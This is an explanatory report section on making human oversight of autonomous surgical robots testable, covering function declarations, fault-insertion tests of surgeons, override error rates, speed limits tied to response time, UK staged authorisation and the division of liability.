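### Declaring what each function needs from people

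Marano and colleagues propose a declaration for every automated function that states its intended tasks, the conditions it needs, how uncertain it is, how it can fail, how it hands over to a person, who may override it and who is accountable for supervising it. One declaration for a whole robot would be less useful, because the same robot may hold tissue well but stitch badly.

The maker's wording determines whether anyone can test a declaration. The entries below describe an imaginary robot that stitches bowel, and their figures are invented.

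| Item | Entry that nobody can check | Entry that an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Suitable patients | No active bleeding; tissue within 2 mm of its planned position |
| Uncertainty | May be less accurate in difficult cases | Stops if its estimated position error exceeds 1 mm |
| Failure modes | May misplace a stitch | Misplaces up to 1 stitch in 10 and does not detect this |
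| Handover plan | The surgeon must be ready to take over | Holds the tissue at constant tension for 60 seconds while the surgeon takes the controls |
| Override rights | Staff may intervene | The surgeon or the bedside assistant can stop either arm without asking |
| Accountable supervisor | The clinical team | One named surgeon, with no other task while the needle is moving |

An assessor could move the tissue 3 mm and see whether the robot stops. The conditions also need to cover complications. Marano and colleagues argue that an arrangement that works during calm suturing can fail once the patient bleeds, because blood hides the field and the surgeon may hold on to tasks that the assistant should take over.

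One reason to keep the declared tasks narrow is that a program can be less accurate on tasks outside its training. Marano and colleagues cite a program for analysing instrument movements that was 97.1% accurate on people who were not in its training data, but only 61–95% accurate on tasks it was not trained for. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a November 2025 white paper for the American surgical society SAGES, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues want developers to build such limits into the product. In their example, a qualified doctor uses a tool on a patient with ulcerative colitis, although it was trained on patients with Crohn's disease, a similar but distinct bowel disease. A built-in check could prevent this mistake before the operation, when nobody has to react quickly.

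The maker would have to test each function separately, and the hospital might need a second surgeon. If supervision took an hour in each of 300 operations a year, the last entry in the table would require 300 hours of a surgeon's time. A declaration also covers only the failures that the maker has thought of, and someone still has to notice when the conditions no longer hold. Bleeding behind the bowel, for example, may be invisible to both the robot and the surgeon. Nobody has yet validated the framework from which Marano and colleagues derive the proposal.

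### Testing surgeons with deliberate faults

The most direct way to find out whether people can catch a machine's errors is to insert some deliberately. The maker of any surgical system could adapt the simulator test suggested for robot takeovers, in which the machine errs without warning and researchers time the surgeon's response. The test has to use the system's real display because, according to Hashimoto and colleagues, how an AI system presents its output can affect how much users trust it and whether they take extra steps to verify it. A redesigned display would therefore need a new test.

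The FDA already recommends user tests for automatic drug controllers whose safety depends on human intervention. In September 2026, the British government's National Commission on healthcare AI recommended that the device regulator guide manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, in design and testing. HSSIB, England's healthcare safety investigator, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). The guidance could include tests with inserted faults, but it could also cover only basic checks, such as whether buttons are large enough.

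The number of faults needed depends on what the maker wants to show. If surgeons catch all of 59 inserted faults, the maker can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%, because a miss rate of 5% would produce that result less than one time in 20 (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). If one decision in 50 contains a fault, the test needs 2,950 decisions. Twenty surgeons could make about 148 decisions each, which would take 49 minutes at one every 20 seconds. That is a modest amount of testing for a surgical robot, but in practice the maker would need more surgeons because one person's results tend to resemble each other.

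Testing takes much longer if faults are as rare as in a good machine. At one fault in 1,000 decisions, the same test would take about 330 hours. Makers will want to insert faults more often than that, but people watch more closely when they have just seen several faults. A device could therefore pass the test, yet a surgeon who has gone six months without seeing an error could still miss one.

The method also misses faults that nobody thinks of inserting. Testing the software under many conditions in a simulated operating room can help find some of these, but a simulator doesn't reproduce the fear of injuring a patient or the tiredness of a fourth operation in one day.

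### Why the test must count wrong overrides

A test that counts only missed errors would give a perfect score to a surgeon who overrides every machine decision, including the correct ones. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and a surgeon catches 10 of the wrong ones but also overrides about 29 (3%) of the 980 correct ones.

missed errors + wrong overrides = 10 + 29.4 = about 39 errors

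Without the surgeon there would have been 20. The calculation assumes that the surgeon corrects every error they catch and that every wrong override replaces a good decision with a bad one.

| Surgeon's behaviour | Machine errors missed | Correct decisions overridden | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly overrides 3% | 10 | 29.4 | 39.4 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly overrides 3% | 2 | 29.4 | 31.4 |
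| Catches 50%, wrongly overrides 0.5% | 10 | 4.9 | 14.9 |
| Overrides everything | 0 | 980 | 980 |

Catching more errors doesn't rescue the surgeon in the third row, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If *p* is the share of machine decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the surgeon catches and *f* the share of correct decisions that the surgeon wrongly overrides, overriding reduces the number of errors only when

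*c* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

A surgeon who catches half of this machine's errors will add more errors than they remove if they wrongly override more than about 1% of its correct decisions. They could override more often and still be useful with a less accurate machine. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, a surgeon who caught half of the errors and wrongly overrode 3% of the correct decisions would reduce the errors to 77. This surgeon reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than 5.7% of the time. A software update that makes the machine more accurate could therefore make helpful supervision harmful, and the maker would have to repeat the test to find out.

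Counting errors treats them as equally harmful, which they rarely are. A missed error might result in a cut bile duct, while a wrong override might waste a stitch. In the original example, the surgeon prevents 10 machine errors but makes 29.4 wrong overrides, so supervision is still worthwhile if the average machine error does more than about three times as much harm as the average wrong override. A test should record pauses separately, since a surgeon who stops the robot for five seconds, looks and lets it continue has usually done no damage.

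Cho and colleagues describe an experiment on drilling for spinal screws in which shared control, with augmented reality and force feedback, outperformed both the human and the robot working alone. Makers could be asked to show the same for their own devices by testing the machine alone, the surgeon alone and the two together.

### Tying speed and force to response time

A maker who knows how fast surgeons respond can limit the machine accordingly. The limit should not rest on the average response, because about half of all responses are slower than that. In the laboratory experiment with coloured letters, the average was 0.55 seconds and one person's times typically had a standard deviation of 0.162 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one response in 20 would take longer than 0.82 seconds. The arm of the rabbit robot needed the equivalent of another 0.29 seconds to catch up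 with its commands. For an instrument 3 mm from an artery, the speed limit would be

3 mm ÷ (0.82 + 0.29) seconds = 2.7 mm per second

The average response would have allowed 3.6 mm per second, and surgeons are probably slower than the volunteers.

The same reasoning works for force. Suppose that tissue tears at a pull of 5 newtons and that a robot's pull can rise by 2 newtons per second. During a response of 1.1 seconds, the pull would grow by 2.2 newtons, so the surgeon needs a warning before it reaches 2.8. Alternatively, the maker could make the pull rise more slowly. (The tearing point is invented, and in a real patient it varies with the tissue.)

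These limits are the easiest of the proposals to check, since an assessor needs only a ruler, a force gauge and a clock. But they would make operations longer. Slowing from 10 to 2.7 mm per second over 600 mm of movement close to vessels, for example, would add almost three minutes. Some machines, such as an eye laser that follows the eye faster than any surgeon could, would be less safe if they had to wait for a person. A sensible rule would let the maker of such a machine prove instead that an automatic safeguard works.

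A speed limit near an artery works only if the robot has located the artery correctly, and a badly registered scan would put the slow zone in the wrong place. Moving slowly also doesn't help if the robot is clipping the wrong duct and the surgeon thinks it is the right one.

The calculation also assumes that the surgeon is watching. Cho and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars use driver monitoring to keep people ready to take over. A surgical robot could monitor the surgeon in a similar way and slow down when the surgeon looks away from the screen. This would reduce the staff's privacy somewhat, and a surgeon can look at the screen without paying attention to it.

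### Recording what people and machines did

Recordings can show whether oversight that worked in a simulator also works in hospitals. Marano and colleagues suggest combining video with device logs, records of where the surgeon looks, and measures of workload. Reviewers could then see when control changed hands, how long the handover took and whether the surgeon knew which mode the robot was in.

A hospital would need someone to review these decisions. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend periodic audits, and compare monitoring AI at the bedside to the work of a clinical pharmacist who checks how a hospital uses its drugs. If each of 1,000 operations contained three overrides and a reviewer spent five minutes on each override, the work would take 250 hours. The hospital would also need to sample uneventful stretches, because reviewing only the overrides would miss errors that nobody noticed.

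When a surgeon stops a robot, even a perfect recording can't show what the robot would have done next, so reviewers may be unable to tell a good override from a wrong one. They could replay the case in a simulator, but the result would only be an estimate. Staff may also hesitate to override the robot if they expect a manager to question each decision to do so.

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission also wants more reporting from makers and regulators. It recommends more regular performance reports on AI devices, a process for makers to report declining performance, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices. These measures might reveal that a robot has become less accurate after an update, but only after the decline has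 occurred.

### Staged authorisation in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up the Commission in September 2025. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations a year later, including one to authorise new AI models in stages. The press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and strict safeguards, and its maker would receive fuller authorisation after showing that the model was safe and performed well in real use.

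HTN reports that the first hospitals would have to show they were ready for AI, and that the maker would gather evidence there under additional risk controls. This approach suits surgery well, because a simulator can't test how a robot performs on every kind of patient. The IDEAL framework for surgical robots, which Marano and colleagues cite, similarly moves from staged development to long-term monitoring.

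A learner driver's instructor can often stop the car in time with a second brake pedal. If a surgeon can't stop a robot in time, close supervision doesn't protect the robot's first patients. The stage meant to be the most cautious would then be relying on supervision, the least tested safeguard. A surgical version of the learner-driver system should therefore begin with hard limits on speed and procedure, and relax them only after tests with deliberately inserted faults.

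Stages must be long to detect rare injuries. If 300 operations pass without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that a robot injures the bile duct in fewer than 0.4% of operations, a maker would need about 750 operations without one such injury. The hospitals chosen for the first stage may also be better staffed than those that buy the robot later, so the later hospitals may not get equally good results. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the Commission's research, said in the press release that the real test would be whether the health service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at scale.

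In its foreword, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) reports that patients, carers and the public consistently stressed human oversight. The Health Foundation held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, and lists oversight as a critical condition for using AI, with accuracy as the top priority. The press release calls for oversight to be "meaningful" but gives no way to measure that. Its most useful recommendations for an operating room are probably those on staged authorisation and human factors, since regulators could use both to require response times.

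The government replied within four weeks. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out initial priorities and next steps. It applies across the UK, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) notes that the MHRA opened applications the same day for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate AI devices. This phase focuses on monitoring after sale. Acceptance doesn't create a legal duty by itself, so makers won't know what staged authorisation requires until the MHRA writes the rules.

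### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green doubts that better-worded duties would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, because they defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and override it when it is right. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, since an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person in charge, when it might otherwise have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

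Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

The argument applies fairly well to surgery. A hospital committee that would reject an unsupervised robot might accept the same robot because a surgeon will be watching it, even if nobody has shown that the surgeon can stop it. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, similarly warns that in "human in the loop" arrangements a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made.

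Defenders of oversight reply that a patient needs a responsible clinician whatever the machine can do. Someone has to obtain consent, notice when the plan no longer suits the patient, and deal with events that no designer expected. If a robot fails during bleeding, the people at the table have to rescue the patient. ai@cam, despite its warning, also insists that accountability cannot be automated and that someone must keep meaningful authority. A government agency can often suspend an algorithm's decision about benefits, but a surgeon can't leave a patient half operated on.

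This reply is convincing about the need for a clinician to be present, but it doesn't show that the clinician can correct every movement of a machine. A surgeon may be essential for deciding to convert to open surgery but still be unable to stop an instrument that reaches an artery in 0.3 seconds. Regulators could keep surgeons responsible for decisions like conversion in all operations, and let a maker count on the surgeon as a safeguard against a particular error only if tests support it. That would adopt the evidence requirement from Green's remedy. Makers could no longer just write "the surgeon must supervise" in the manual, and some useful machines might reach patients later.

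Public review is harder to transfer. Few members of the public can judge a suturing robot, and a separate vote for every device would be impractical. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also suggests, in its summary of the evidence it received, that governance, oversight or training may deal with some problems better than a national rule would.

### Who is liable when the surgeon could not have intervened

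In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The operator's taking the blame protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had shaped the situation they faced.

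The pilots did make serious mistakes, which is consistent with Elish's point that people can take all the blame for failures that the system they work in made likely. A surgeon who has watched a robot for an hour and has one second to take over is in a similar position.

Hashimoto and colleagues, who include a law professor, divide liability among three parties:

- A developer may be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn users about known limits.
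- A hospital may be liable for buying an unsuitable system, skipping updates or keeping a system that performs badly.
- A surgeon may be liable for following a wrong recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong.

They still regard the surgeon as the final decision-maker, and note that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool. Refusing the AI's advice isn't a safe choice either. In a survey of the public they cite, clinicians who rejected AI advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame if the patient did badly. Companies can also use contracts to pass their share of the risk to the hospital.

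There is little case law on how these responsibilities fit together. Congdon, in *AI in the OR*, calls the question unresolved and gives the TruDi navigation system as an example. A respondent quoted in HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability post market surveillance innovation* (2026) thought existing law could handle simple cases of harm but might not give companies enough reason to manage the risks in complicated ones.

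Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, says the Commission recognised the danger that clinicians become a "liability sink". The organisation has an interest in the matter because it helps to pay when doctors lose. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Medical Protection's deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, agrees with the Commission that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. But she is disappointed that it made no specific recommendation to update product liability law. The Commission instead wants contracts between makers and hospitals to set out who controls which risks, which is quicker than changing the law but favours the side with better lawyers.

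Hashimoto and colleagues propose certifying surgeons for each AI tool, with training on its known failures and on when to override it. This training would take time for every tool, and probably again after major updates. It should help surgeons recognise errors, but certification doesn't shorten the time they need to move a foot. It could even worsen the problem Elish describes, because a certified surgeon looks more blameworthy when an error gets through.

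Tests with inserted faults could help divide liability more fairly between surgeons and makers. A surgeon's liability depends on what a reasonably prudent surgeon would have noticed, which experts now have to argue about after the injury. If a maker had tested 20 trained surgeons and 17 had missed the same fault, it would be hard to call another surgeon negligent for missing it in a real operation, and the maker would have to explain why it sold a device that relied on surgeons to catch it. If 19 had caught it in time, the surgeon would have more to explain. Makers who feared this use of the results might test as little as possible, so regulators would have to require both the tests and disclosure of the results.
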